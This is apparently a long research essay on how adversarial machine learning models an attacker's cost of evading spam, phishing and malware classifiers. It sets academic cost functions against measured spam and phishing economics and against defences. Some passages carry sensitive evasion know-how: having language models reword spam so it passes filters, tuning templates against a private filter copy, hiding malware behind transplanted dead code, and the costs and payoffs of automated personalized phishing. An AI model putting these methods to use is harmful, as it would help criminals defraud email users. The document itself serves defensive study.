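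The argument that a spammer can always make a change in two steps supports the triangle inequality for labour. It is less convincing for lost sales, because the customer reads only the final version. For example, "complimentary" can replace "free", and "flattering" can replace "complimentary" in its other sense, but a customer who reads "flattering pills" won't know that the pills are free.

The synonym test could run into this problem. Replacing a word twice in a row would cost 2, while changing it directly to the final word was impossible if that word was not a synonym of the first. In such cases, the theorem that lets the filter test changes one at a time does not apply, and the filter may miss some of the originals behind a message. This might be one reason the filter recovered less in that scenario, though nobody seems to have checked.

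Additivity is the most convenient property and probably the least realistic. Both the spammer's dynamic program and the filter's theorem require the total cost to be a sum over features. Kireev and colleagues defend the general idea, since changing more features usually costs an attacker more, and some other models limit each feature separately without adding up the changes. But the work involved often grows more slowly than the number of changes. Pasting in a hundred-word paragraph from a news site takes about as much work as typing one word.

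Spammers can also share costs between messages. In the 2004 model, the spammer decides about each message separately, which is correct only if disguising one message doesn't make the next one cheaper to disguise. Suppose a program that rewords messages costs 1,000 to write and nothing to run, and each disguised message gains 20. The program is worth writing for any batch of more than 50 messages, but not for a single message.

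### Distances that began as prices

Before the L1, L2 and L∞ distances became limits on changes to images, researchers on spam used them as prices. Lowd and Meek used an L1 distance with a weight aᵢ for each feature i. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended this to the whole weighted Lp family:

W(x, x') = (Σ cᵢ |x'ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

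Here x is the message the attacker would most like to send, and cᵢ is the weight of feature i. A weight of zero means the attacker doesn't care about the feature, and an infinite weight means it must stay as it is. Nelson and colleagues considered L1 the natural choice for spam because it measures how much the sender has edited. They suggested large weights for items the spammer has strong reason to keep, such as the web address the victim is supposed to visit.

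The exponent p sets how the cost grows with the number of edits. With a weight of 1 on every word, adding words costs:

| Words added | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

At p = 1 the costs add up as in the 2004 model. At p = 2 each extra word adds less to the cost than the last, and at p = ½ it adds more, which better matches a buyer who overlooks one odd word but not ten. However, the p = ½ cost violates the triangle inequality, since adding two words together costs 4 and adding them one at a time costs 1 + 1 = 2.

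When every feature is yes-or-no, changing p raises every total to the same power, so the lowest-cost disguise stays the same but its cost changes. A spammer with a gain of 20 could profitably add 4 words at p = ½, 19 at p = 1 and 399 at p = 2. An attacker who has no gain to weigh against the cost, and just looks for the nearest message that passes, would choose the same message whatever p is.

With features that can take any value, p also affects how hard the attacker's search is. Nelson and colleagues studied filters whose blocked messages form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two blocked messages stays inside it. Under L1, an attacker who can only submit messages and see the verdict can get close to the minimum evasion cost with a manageable number of queries, by searching up and down along each feature. Under L2, a manageable number of queries is not enough in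 the worst case. By their formula, getting within 10% of the minimum with 100 features could take more than 10³⁷ queries. A researcher who chose L2 for convenience might therefore conclude that such filters are safe, even though a spammer whose costs add up across edits, as in L1, can evade them quite easily.

Kireev and colleagues say that researchers largely replaced costs with Lp and other mathematical distances after the discovery that small changes could fool image classifiers. Such distances were already in use, as Nelson and colleagues' paper shows, but their meaning changed. The spam papers used distance to measure what the attacker gave up, with a different weight for each feature if necessary, while the image papers used it to represent what a viewer would fail to notice and normally counted every pixel the same.

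### Replacing a word with its equivalent

A weighted distance treats each word separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that one word can substitute for another. Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* gives the examples of "money" and "cash", and of "clearance" and the misspelling "claerance". Replacing "money" with "cash" has an L1 distance of 2, because one word is removed and another is added, but the customer gets the same message.

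Their model puts each word i in a class Fᵢ with all its acceptable substitutes. The cost of a disguise is

W(x, x') = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x'ⱼ − xᵢ|

where the minimum runs over the words j in Fᵢ that the spammer has added or removed. (A class in which nothing changed adds no cost.) Suppose the spammer replaces "money" with "cash". The original had a 1 for "money", and the new message has a 1 for "cash", so the difference is zero. The original had a 0 for "cash", and the new message has a 0 for "money", so that difference is zero too. The swap is free. Deleting "money" without a substitute still costs the full weight of the word.

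This is a problem for filters because engineers commonly discard features that do little to separate spam from real mail. They do this because a filter with too many features can learn chance patterns in its training set. Rare synonyms and misspellings are obvious candidates for removal.

Suppose the word "money" adds 1.5 to a message's log-odds when present and subtracts 0.2 when absent, while "cash" adds 1.3 when present and subtracts 0.1 when absent. In a filter that uses both words, swapping "money" for "cash" lowers their total contribution from 1.4 to 1.1. In a filter that has discarded "cash", the swap lowers the total from 1.5 to −0.2. If a message starts 1.0 over the threshold, the first filter still blocks it after the swap, but the second lets it through.

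Li and Vorobeychik tested this on three collections. Their Enron set used 3,172 emails for training and 2,000 for testing in each of five rounds, half of them spam. They ranked words by the difference in how often they occur in spam and in real mail, and trained filters on the top 5 to 1,000. They used 5 to 500 features for Ling-Spam and 5 to 200 for a set of web advertisements. On each collection, they tested naive Bayes, two kinds of support vector machine and a neural network against a simulated attacker that queried the filter to search for evasions with a low cost-function value.

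Without an attacker, adding features typically stopped reducing the error after a certain point. With an attacker, the best number of features was higher, under both the ordinary distance and the version with substitutes. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the filter's mistakes. Substitution considerably lowered the cost of an attack, and lowered it more as the classes of substitutes grew.

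The size of the effect depends on what counts as a substitute. In the main Enron test, words counted as substitutes if they differed by at most two letters. "Clearance" is still recognizable with two letters changed, but the same rule would let a spammer replace "free" with "tree" at no cost. The test therefore probably allows some substitutes that no customer would understand and leaves out real synonyms such as "cash".

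A simple remedy is to give the filter one feature per class, which is on if any member of the class appears, so that swapping "money" for "cash" changes nothing. Filters with these class features often did significantly better than two existing game-based methods on the Enron mail, but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Li and Vorobeychik's own game-based method beat the alternatives on all three collections. It used more features as they allowed the attacker more queries. In those comparisons the attacker had only 5 or 10 queries, far fewer than Lowd and Meek's attacker typically made.

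Removing features can also help the defender if those features are low-cost to change. Allagan and colleagues examined this with 11,055 websites and 30 features. For all four of their classifiers, the median minimum cost of evasion was 2, and most of the changes were to three low-cost features.

They then cut the list to eight features, most of them hard to change. The median stayed at 2 because they had kept the security certificate, which an attacker can obtain for free within a day. Under the stricter cost function, 17 to 19% of the phishing sites could no longer evade three of the four classifiers. These sites already had a certificate that looked legitimate, so the attacker had no low-cost change left. The shorter list also made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary data, with the best one dropping from 96.5% to 90.4%.

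The median of 2 comes largely from the researchers' own price table. It doubled to 4 when they doubled the prices of the cheap changes. The order of the prices matters more than their size, and editing a page is plausibly easier than acquiring years of web traffic. The data are old, though, and Allagan and colleagues say anyone using the method today would have to check it on current features.

### Editing a message and editing its features

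All of these cost functions assign costs to feature changes, but spammers edit messages. Adding "meeting" is one edit that changes one feature, so it hardly matters whether the cost is assigned to the edit or to the feature change. Other tricks are harder to represent this way.

Misspelling poses a mild problem for a cost function based on features. If "claerance" is not on the filter's word list, the function treats the misspelling as a deletion of "clearance", although most customers can still read the word. Li and Vorobeychik's equivalence classes solve this if the filter's owner thought of the misspelling in advance.

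A spammer can also move the whole pitch into an image. If the pitch contains thirty words that the filter measures, this removes all thirty from the text. At a cost of 1 per word, the change has a cost of 30, so under the model a spammer with a gain of 20 would never make it. In reality, the spammer takes one screenshot and loses any customers whose mail programs don't display images. Putting the pitch on a web page and sending only a link has much the same effect.

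Changing the sender produces the opposite error, an underestimate of the spammer's effort. Sahami and colleagues' filter had a yes-or-no feature for whether the sender's address ended in .edu. If a spammer breaks into a university account to satisfy it, the change counts as a distance of 1, the same as adding the word "meeting". If the filter measured only words, it would register no change, and the cost function would assign the break-in a cost of zero.

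Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, built a general framework around this difference. They call an actual email or program an object in the problem space, which the classifier turns into a point in the feature space. This conversion is easy, but there may be no practical way to turn a chosen point back into an object. A spammer who knows which words a message should contain, for example, still has to work out how to write one that contains them and sells something.

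In their framework, a real attack has to meet four kinds of constraint. The attacker must be able to make the edit, the edited object must still work as intended, it must look plausible to a person, and the edit must survive any cleaning before classification. Invisible comments inside words fail the last constraint once a filter strips them out.

An edit can also change features that the attacker did not intend to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If δ is the intended change and η is the side effect, the classifier receives x + δ + η. Side effects can make the object look more or less suspicious, and for software they are generally infeasible to work out in advance.

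"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proved that an attack on the real object exists only if an attack on its features exists, given the right limits on how the features can change. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce any permitted combination of features. This is roughly true of images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately, but not of most programs. These results only concern whether an attack exists, so a cost based on features can still be far higher or lower than the attacker's real cost.

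Their experiment with Android malware shows how large the error can be. One common defence spreads a classifier's weight evenly over many features. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) explains that an attacker then has to change more features to escape detection. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both a standard detector and a version hardened this way, using about 170,000 apps. They copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true, so the added code never ran but still changed what the detector measured.

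Pierazzi and colleagues got every malicious app past both detectors, not counting apps on which their software tools crashed. The hardened detector forced them to change more features, but one piece of transplanted code brings many features with it, and the finished apps had similar size and complexity whichever detector they were meant to fool. Most apps took under 100 seconds to modify. The researchers concluded that measuring an attacker's effort by Lp distance had overestimated the protection. Their timings leave out the work of building the attack program, which an attacker can also spread across thousands of apps.

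A cost function that describes attackers badly may still be good enough for training a filter. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. They knew that Lp distance was a poor measure of how hard a change is for an attacker. Inserting many no-op instructions changes the features a lot without harming the attack, while removing a single JavaScript tag can disable it.

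They retrained each detector in two ways. One used simulated attackers that changed features directly and were penalized by the squared L2 distance of the change. The other used EvadeML, a program that edits real PDF files and checks that they still behave maliciously. They then attacked the retrained detectors with EvadeML. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

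| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on feature changes | Retrained on real edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R (file content) | 2% | 100% | 96% |

The simple distance approximated real edits poorly for the two detectors that examine a file's structure, but it was entirely adequate for the one that uses metadata and keyword counts. Whether a cost function is good enough therefore depends on the features as well as the attacker. However, PDFRate-R's perfect score came with lower accuracy on ordinary files, particularly when the owner could tolerate very few false alarms.

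Tong and colleagues improved the results for the structural detectors by identifying "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, and stopping the simulated attacker from changing them. This amounts to giving those features Nelson and colleagues' infinite weight. The conserved features were not necessarily the ones that best separated malicious files from harmless ones. For example, a missing author name is a good sign of malware only because attackers don't bother to add one, though they easily could.

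The detectors trained on EvadeML's real edits proved fragile when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. Those trained on feature changes, with the conserved features kept fixed, held up well against all of them, including an attack that disguised the conserved features by rewriting tags such as "/JavaScript" as character codes.

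## What spam earns and what evasion costs

Dalvi and colleagues made up the values in their 2004 tests, in which a delivered spam was worth 20 and an extra word cost 1. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured part of what real spam earned by counting the purchases that people tried to make after receiving spam from Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Other researchers have since found prices for rewording emails, running botnets and opening fake accounts. These figures show which parts of the 2004 spammer's calculation resemble a real spammer's, but they don't add up to a complete cost function.

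### 28 sales from 347.6 million emails

Storm's operators ran a few master servers. Infected "worker" computers requested instructions, and other infected computers, called proxies, relayed the requests and replies. Each set of instructions contained a message template, a list of addresses, and word lists that the worker used to make every message slightly different.

Storm turned an infected computer into a proxy if other machines could reach it from the internet. The researchers therefore infected eight machines of their own and waited for workers to connect. As instructions passed through, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to their own copy of the online pharmacy that Storm was advertising. The same people would have received the spam anyway, but anyone who clicked reached a harmless site. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, and those who pressed "Checkout" got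 an error page. The researchers counted each checkout attempt as a sale, although they couldn't know whether the payment would have gone through.

Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the pharmacy campaign produced these results:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | about 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Placed in an inbox | unknown | unknown |
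| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The purchases came to $2,731.88, which is about $7.90 per million emails sent, or $33 per million accepted. Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate that spam delivery retailed for just under $80 per million emails. At that price, sending this campaign would have cost nearly $28,000, ten times its revenue. A spammer selling the pills on commission would have lost even more, because pharmacies paid only 40 to 50% of each sale. The researchers calculated that paid delivery would have to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile.

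But Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so somebody presumably found it profitable. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were selling the pills themselves and so didn't pay the retail price of sending spam. The pharmacy spam went to almost exactly the same mix of email providers as Storm's messages for infecting new computers, and both used addresses taken from the hard drives of infected machines. Smaller campaigns on the same botnet shared neither trait. If the researchers were right, the main cost of delivery was building and maintaining the botnet's software, which they guessed would take two or three good programmers.

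They estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. On that basis, the whole campaign would have taken in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously at the same rate. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertise gross around $200 million a year worldwide, while spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Each dollar of spam revenue therefore costs Americans about $100 on average, so the filter's owner and the spammer have very different amounts at stake.

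Kanich and colleagues strongly warned other researchers against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions elsewhere. With only 28 sales, chance could easily have made the total 20 or 36. Results also differed greatly between campaigns on the same botnet. In one that offered an electronic postcard, 316 of about 84 million emails led someone to download and run a program from the linked website (the researchers had substituted a harmless one). That is 47 times the pharmacy's rate, and the operators would have gained newly infected computers instead of money.

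### What one more delivered message is worth

The gain in the 2004 model is how much more a particular message is worth to the spammer if the filter passes it than if the filter blocks it. The right figure is revenue divided by the number of messages that reached inboxes, which the researchers couldn't measure. Neither $7.90 nor $33 per million is that figure, because a server can accept a message and then file it as junk.

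They had some evidence from test accounts they had added to Storm's address lists to see where the pharmacy spam ended up. The share that reached the inbox was 0.00683% at Gmail, 0.00173% at Yahoo, and zero at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university, on a slightly permissive setting, let through 0.131%. The table shows, for several overall inbox delivery rates, what a message in an inbox would have been worth and how many people would have had to click.

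| Share of sent emails reaching an inbox | Revenue per inbox message | Share of inbox messages leading to a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 23.8% (every accepted message) | 0.0033 cents | 0.013% |
| 1% | 0.079 cents | 0.3% |
| 0.131% (the university's rate) | 0.60 cents | 2.3% |
| 0.00683% (Gmail's rate) | 11.5 cents | 44% |

The top row assumes that nobody filtered mail after accepting it, and the bottom row assumes that nearly half of the people who received an advertisement for pills clicked on it. Neither assumption is believable. The researchers also found many small email domains that seemed to have no effective defence against spam, and these probably account for most of the messages that got through. The true gain was therefore most likely a fraction of a cent, but the highest plausible value is still at least a hundred times the lowest.

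Even a good estimate of this average could mislead a spammer deciding whether to improve a disguise, because a better disguise reaches people whose filters had been working, and they may be less likely to buy than people with no filter. The researchers attributed most of the difference in response rates between countries to things like filter quality and how well users had learned to recognize spam.

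If the gain is 0.6 cents, adding a word at the ratio in the 2004 tests costs a twentieth of that, or 0.03 cents. Nobody could pay a person that little to edit one email, so the ratio is realistic only if a machine does the editing or if one edit can be used in many emails.

### Rewriting a template or rewriting every email

For *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) paid $2.45 to have GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 1,443 spam emails, or about 0.17 cents each. They took old spam from a public collection and kept the messages that the open-source filter SpamAssassin caught. They asked the model to make the text less aggressive, replace words typical of spam and preserve all the links, then ran the results through the same filter.

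They did this once with the original headers, the lines that record things like a message's route and mail program, and once with only a few basic headers. For comparison, they also replaced spam-like words one at a time from a prepared list of more than 750.

| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught before any change | 1,457 | 189 |
| Passed after word-for-word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |
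| Passed after rewriting by the model | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

The 73.7% that Josten and Weis emphasized comes from the few spam messages the filter still caught after they had removed most of the headers. Without those headers, it missed 91% of the spam even before the rewriting. With full headers, the filter still blocked nine tenths of the rewritten spam, because the rewriting doesn't hide evidence outside the text.

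Word-for-word replacement failed here, but in the 2004 synonym test naive Bayes missed 408 of 481 altered spams. The 2004 spammer knew exactly how much each word counted, while this one worked from a general list against a filter that also uses headers.

At 0.17 cents each, rewriting a million emails separately costs $1,700, more than 200 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million sent. But those earnings are averaged over all messages, while the rewriting is meant to rescue blocked ones, so its cost should be compared with the gain from each rescued message. If rewriting always turned a blocked message into a delivered one, it would pay whenever that gain exceeded 0.17 cents, which would require that fewer than about 1.6 million of Storm's emails, or 0.46% of those sent, reached inboxes. At the success rate of 9.4%, each rescued message costs about 1.8 cents, and the inbox share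 would have to be below about 0.04%. Rewriting every email separately was therefore probably unprofitable for this kind of spam, though the lack of a figure for the inbox share leaves some doubt.

If the spammer instead rewrites the template once, the total cost is the same 0.17 cents however many people receive it. Even at the lowest gain in the table, the spammer recovers this after 52 additional messages reach an inbox. Josten and Weis made the same point, noting that a spam email typically goes to thousands of addresses.

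In general, suppose a change has a one-off cost F and a further cost c for each email sent, and it raises the share of emails that reach inboxes by d. If the spammer sends n emails and each one in an inbox is worth g, the change pays when

n · d · g > F + n · c

The 2004 rule is the case of a single message whose disguise is certain to work, so n and d are both 1 and the two costs add up to W. When n is large, the one-off cost hardly matters. Filters can limit n by learning to recognize a template, but the limit would have to be severe for the one-off cost to matter. If a template were useless after 10,000 emails, a new one for every 10,000 would still cost only 17 cents per million emails.

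Lost sales don't shrink in this way, because a weaker pitch earns less from every message that arrives, including those that would have arrived anyway. If a rewrite doubles the share of messages reaching inboxes but halves the sales from each one that arrives, the spammer gains nothing, however cheap the rewrite was. Of the meanings researchers have given W, persuasiveness therefore matters most for bulk spam, and labour matters much less. Josten and Weis measured an average similarity of about 0.8 between the old and new texts, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, but that score doesn't measure how well the new texts would sell.

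### How many spammers use language models

Spammers do seem to find machine rewriting worth its price. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study done with the security company Barracuda, estimated that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam in its sample. The estimate for business email compromise, in which the sender impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, was at least 14%. The researchers calibrated their detection methods on email from before the release of ChatGPT, when almost no email text came from a language model, to measure how often the methods wrongly flagged human writing.

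Model-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes spam emails that appear to be reworded versions of one another, and compares this to marketers' A/B testing, where they send several versions and keep the one that works best. This falls between rewriting one template and rewriting every email. The spammer pays for a handful of versions and spreads the cost over everyone who receives them. Testing versions on live recipients also measures evasion and persuasion together, so the spammer doesn't need to know the filter's weights or estimate lost sales separately.

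According to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao said that attackers were mainly using AI to get past filters and correct their language. The researchers inferred these purposes from the emails because they couldn't observe the senders.

The sample consists of emails that Barracuda detected, so every disguise in it failed against at least one filter. The sample therefore understates model-written spam's share of all spam if such spam evades detection more often than other spam, and overstates it if less often. The study is good evidence that spammers consider rewriting worth trying, but it can't show how often rewriting works.

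Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied criminals' own discussions in a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from underground forums. They found AI in use mainly in schemes that were already large and automated and that earned little per victim, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. It had done little to help unskilled newcomers, who got more use from ready-made scripts. They thought the safeguards on mainstream models were having some effect. Josten and Weis also ran into safeguards in 2024. GPT-3.5 refused roughly a fifth to a quarter of their requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%, so the price of 0.17 cents applied only to a model that did not refuse.

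### The price of a personal email

Phishing emails, which try to make the recipient open a malicious link or give away a password, can earn far more per click than advertisements for pills, so an attacker can afford to write each one separately. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its security training. A program searched the web for each email address, language models summarized the results, and another model used the summary to write a personalized email. Preparing 4,010 emails cost about $120, or 3 cents each, mostly for renting a graphics processor for 50 hours.

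| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized by language models | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalized by a researcher | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent rather than emails delivered.) These rates exclude the effect of filters, because the university had put the sending server on its list of trusted senders. They may also be lower than the rates for unprepared targets, since everyone had received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming.

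Part of the near tripling in click rate that Czybik and colleagues attributed to personalization comes from who received which email. Most of the generic emails went to people the program had found nothing about online. The researchers also sent the generic model-written email to three control groups of about 100 people with public profiles, and 7.6%, 7.2% and 5.6% of them clicked. Compared with these groups, personalization added only about 3.6 percentage points, so each extra click cost about 80 cents instead of the 45 cents implied by the table. Both the 3.6 points and the 80 cents are imprecise because the control groups are small.

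Whether 80 cents per click is a good price depends on what a click is worth. Each visit to Storm's pharmacy brought in 26 cents on average, so personal emails would have lost money there. For phishing, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) used a payoff of $136 per victim and three guesses at the chance that a click leads to a payoff. A click is worth 82 cents at 0.6%, $3.20 at 2.35%, and $10.74 at 7.9%. Personalization roughly breaks even at the lowest rate and pays well at the other two.

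Heiding and colleagues also counted the fixed cost of building a phishing tool, which a price per email leaves out. They estimated that their own tool took 260 hours to build, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage. In their test on 101 volunteers, 54% clicked on a fully automated email, the same share as for emails written by human experts. At the middle conversion rate and low foreign wages, their figures give a profit of about $1.63 per email, so the attacker recovers the cost of the tool after 9,878 emails. Breaking even takes 2,832 emails at the highest conversion rate and 45,860 at the lowest.

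The number of emails needed depends heavily on the click rate. If only 10.4% of recipients click, as at the German university, and nothing else changes, the profit per email at the middle conversion rate falls to about 25 cents, and the attacker needs roughly 66,000 emails to recover the development cost. At the lowest rate the attacker never recovers it, because each email brings in slightly less than it costs to send. The original calculation is probably also too favourable to the attacker because it doesn't count the time needed to turn a click into money.

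### Costs outside the text of the message

Even with perfect wording, the pharmacy spammer could still have lost most of the messages. Records from another botnet, Cutwail, show why. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, describes the contents of 16 Cutwail servers, which the researchers obtained in August 2010 after asking hosting companies to shut the servers down. Cutwail's operators rented the botnet to other criminals and provided a web interface, an instruction manual and a support team.

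Mail servers accepted only 30.3% of 1.7 trillion attempted emails. Of the failures, 53.3% were due to invalid addresses and 16.9% to blacklists of known spam-sending computers. Only 3.5% came with a notice that the content looked like spam. Most of the recorded failures had nothing to do with wording, though the 3.5% figure understates its effect because servers often accept a message and then file it as junk without telling the sender.

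Computers that send spam are blacklisted quickly. About 13% of Cutwail's were on a blacklist within an hour of coming online, 75% within six hours and 90% within about 18. Kanich and colleagues found 81% of Storm's reporting workers on a single blacklist at some point. A spammer therefore has to keep replacing senders, even if the text filter is never updated.

Replacing the botnet's computers was cheap. Flyingpenguin's *The Underground Spam Economy* quotes Stone-Gross and colleagues, who put the recurring cost of maintaining the botnet at perhaps $1,500 to $15,000. About 121,000 computers were online each day, so that is between 1 and 12 cents per computer. Each one got about 27,000 emails a day accepted during the four weeks with detailed records. Even if the operators had replaced every computer every day at the higher price, this would have added less than $5 per million accepted emails.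 Storm's pharmacy earned $33 per million accepted, so a botnet owner with similar costs could have made a profit even when the retail price of sending spam would have ruined a customer.

Address lists cost money too. Dark Reading reported that the researchers valued the largest list, with more than 1.5 billion addresses, at an estimated $10,000 to $20,000. That is roughly $7 to $13 per million addresses, about as much as Storm's pharmacy took in from mailing a million addresses once. A spammer would have to use such a list many times, and at least half of it might be out of date.

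Spammers on social networks and shopping sites need accounts, which usually require a phone number that can receive a text message with a code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, introduced an index of what vendors charge to supply such codes for fake accounts. It covers more than 500 platforms in every country. These are average prices over the year to July 2025:

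| Country of the phone number | Average price | | Platform | Average price worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

A classifier might record the country of an account's phone number as a single feature. Setting it to Japan costs 60 times as much as setting it to Russia, although each is one change. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Governments can therefore raise this part of W without any change to the classifier.

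A working account can cost more than its list price. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid the American average of 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms can now recognize. To find the cost per message, a spammer has to divide the price of an account, like the price of a template, by the number of messages the account sends before the platform closes it.

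Spammers may find it harder to collect payment than to deliver their messages. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) cites earlier research that traced purchases from spam and found that the vast majority went through a handful of banks, which were far harder to replace than web domains or hosting. It describes this as a recurring pattern, in which accounts, traffic and infrastructure are cheap and easy to expand, while ways of collecting money are scarce and subject to identity checks.

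In the 2004 model, blocking a spammer's payments lowers the gain and leaves W unchanged. In the running example, a delivered message is worth 4 and the cheapest disguise costs 2.5. If the spammer's bank rejected half of the payments, the gain would fall to 2 and the spammer would stop disguising the message, even though the filter and the cost of each word hadn't changed.

Spammers also have to keep their websites running after the email goes out, since a tenth of the visits to the pharmacy came between a week and a month later. Hosting, domain names and software are mostly fixed costs, and so is much of the dull work that Hughes and colleagues identify as a barrier to growth, such as administration, customer management and moving the proceeds.

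Legal risk is harder to price. The expected penalty depends on running the operation at all, and perhaps on its size, but not on the wording of the messages. Cutwail's operators and customers lost more than 20 servers in one action, regardless of how they disguised their spam. The model can include such a loss only as a general cost of operating, which affects whether a spammer starts but not the choice between words such as "meeting" and "regards".

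### Where real spammers resemble the model

Cutwail's customers followed a procedure quite close to the 2004 algorithm. Each control server had its own copy of SpamAssassin. After a customer wrote a template, the system automatically ran it through the filter, and the customer could adjust it until it passed. Like the spammer in that algorithm, the customer knew a filter, changed the template only if the filter would block the original, and stopped at the threshold. Searching with a private copy is also free and invisible, unlike sending the thousands of test emails that Lowd and Meek's attacker needed. However, the copy may differ from the filters that recipients use.

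Attackers also have good reason to choose a cheaper method over a more effective one, as the model assumes. In the German experiment, the researcher's emails got more than twice the click rate of the automated ones, but each took seven minutes to prepare. At $10 an hour, that is $1.17 per email, or about $4.80 per click, compared with 29 cents per click for the automated emails. An attacker who values all clicks equally would send automated emails until there were no new recipients left.

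Despite the volume of spam, Kanich and colleagues thought the profit margin on the pharmacy campaign might be small enough for new defences to make it unprofitable. If a small increase in the cost of evasion is enough to end a campaign, a filter doesn't have to be impossible to evade.

The spammer in the 2004 model cannot choose to send nothing. If disguising a message costs too much, the spammer sends it undisguised at no cost, and the filter blocks it. At the retail price of $80 per million messages, sending a message that is sure to be blocked loses money. A customer paying that price would have had to decide whether to send Storm's pharmacy spam at all before deciding how to word it, and on the measured figures should not have sent it.

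### Attackers who want something other than money

Heiding and colleagues left espionage, sabotage and political attacks out of their calculation because they couldn't put a price on the results. The 2004 model requires only that the attacker can compare the gain with the cost, so it can still apply to these attacks. A government can decide that reading a rival's email is worth a million dollars even though it won't earn any money from it. However, the filter's owner has no sales figures or market prices for estimating that gain.

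The account market shows traces of such buyers. The University of Cambridge team examined the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that fake account prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns were buying accounts. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number, so campaigns need accounts with local numbers, while they can use Facebook accounts registered anywhere. These prices therefore depend partly on how many other attackers are buying, which a fixed W can't represent.

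Some motives are unrelated to the result of the message. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to cybercrime valued friendships and a sense of community as much as the skills they learned. Someone who enjoys beating a filter may count the work of evasion as a benefit. Some changes would then have a negative cost, which the adversary-aware filter doesn't allow for.

The assumption that the gains from separate messages add up also fails for an attacker who needs only one success. Suppose a spy wants access to any one account in an organization, and recipients decide independently whether to click. At the control groups' click rate of about 6.8%, generic emails to 20 people have a 76% chance of producing at least one click. Personalized emails, at 10.4%, raise this to 89%. If the spy writes to 100 people, generic emails have a 99.9% chance, so personalizing them adds almost nothing. The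 gain from disguising one message therefore depends on how many others the spy sends, whereas a spammer selling pills gains roughly the same from each additional inbox.

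## Defences trained against attackers who weigh cost and gain

Dalvi and colleagues added the spammer's costs to a filter that had already learned its weights. Later researchers included attackers' costs in training, so that a classifier learns to rely less on features that attackers can change at little cost. The main experiments date from about 2019 to 2022, as do the classifiers and prices they used.

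### Trees that allow for cheap and expensive changes

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* describes a classifier for tweets that link to harmful websites. The researchers judged how hard each of its 25 features would be for a spammer to change. They assigned each feature one of four cost classes for raising its value and one for lowering it.

| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
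|---|---|---|
| Distance between the servers that a link passes through | High | Negligible |
| Average number of domains sharing a landing page's server | High | Negligible |
| Average number of IP addresses per landing page | Low | High |
| Number of tweets from the account | Negligible | Medium |
| Number of hashtags | Negligible | Low |

Spammers use whatever machines they can get, often in several countries, so they can't easily shorten the distance between those machines. The landing page holds the harmful content and usually needs an expensive host that tolerates crime, so spreading it over more servers is costly. Sending more tweets costs no money but makes the account more conspicuous.

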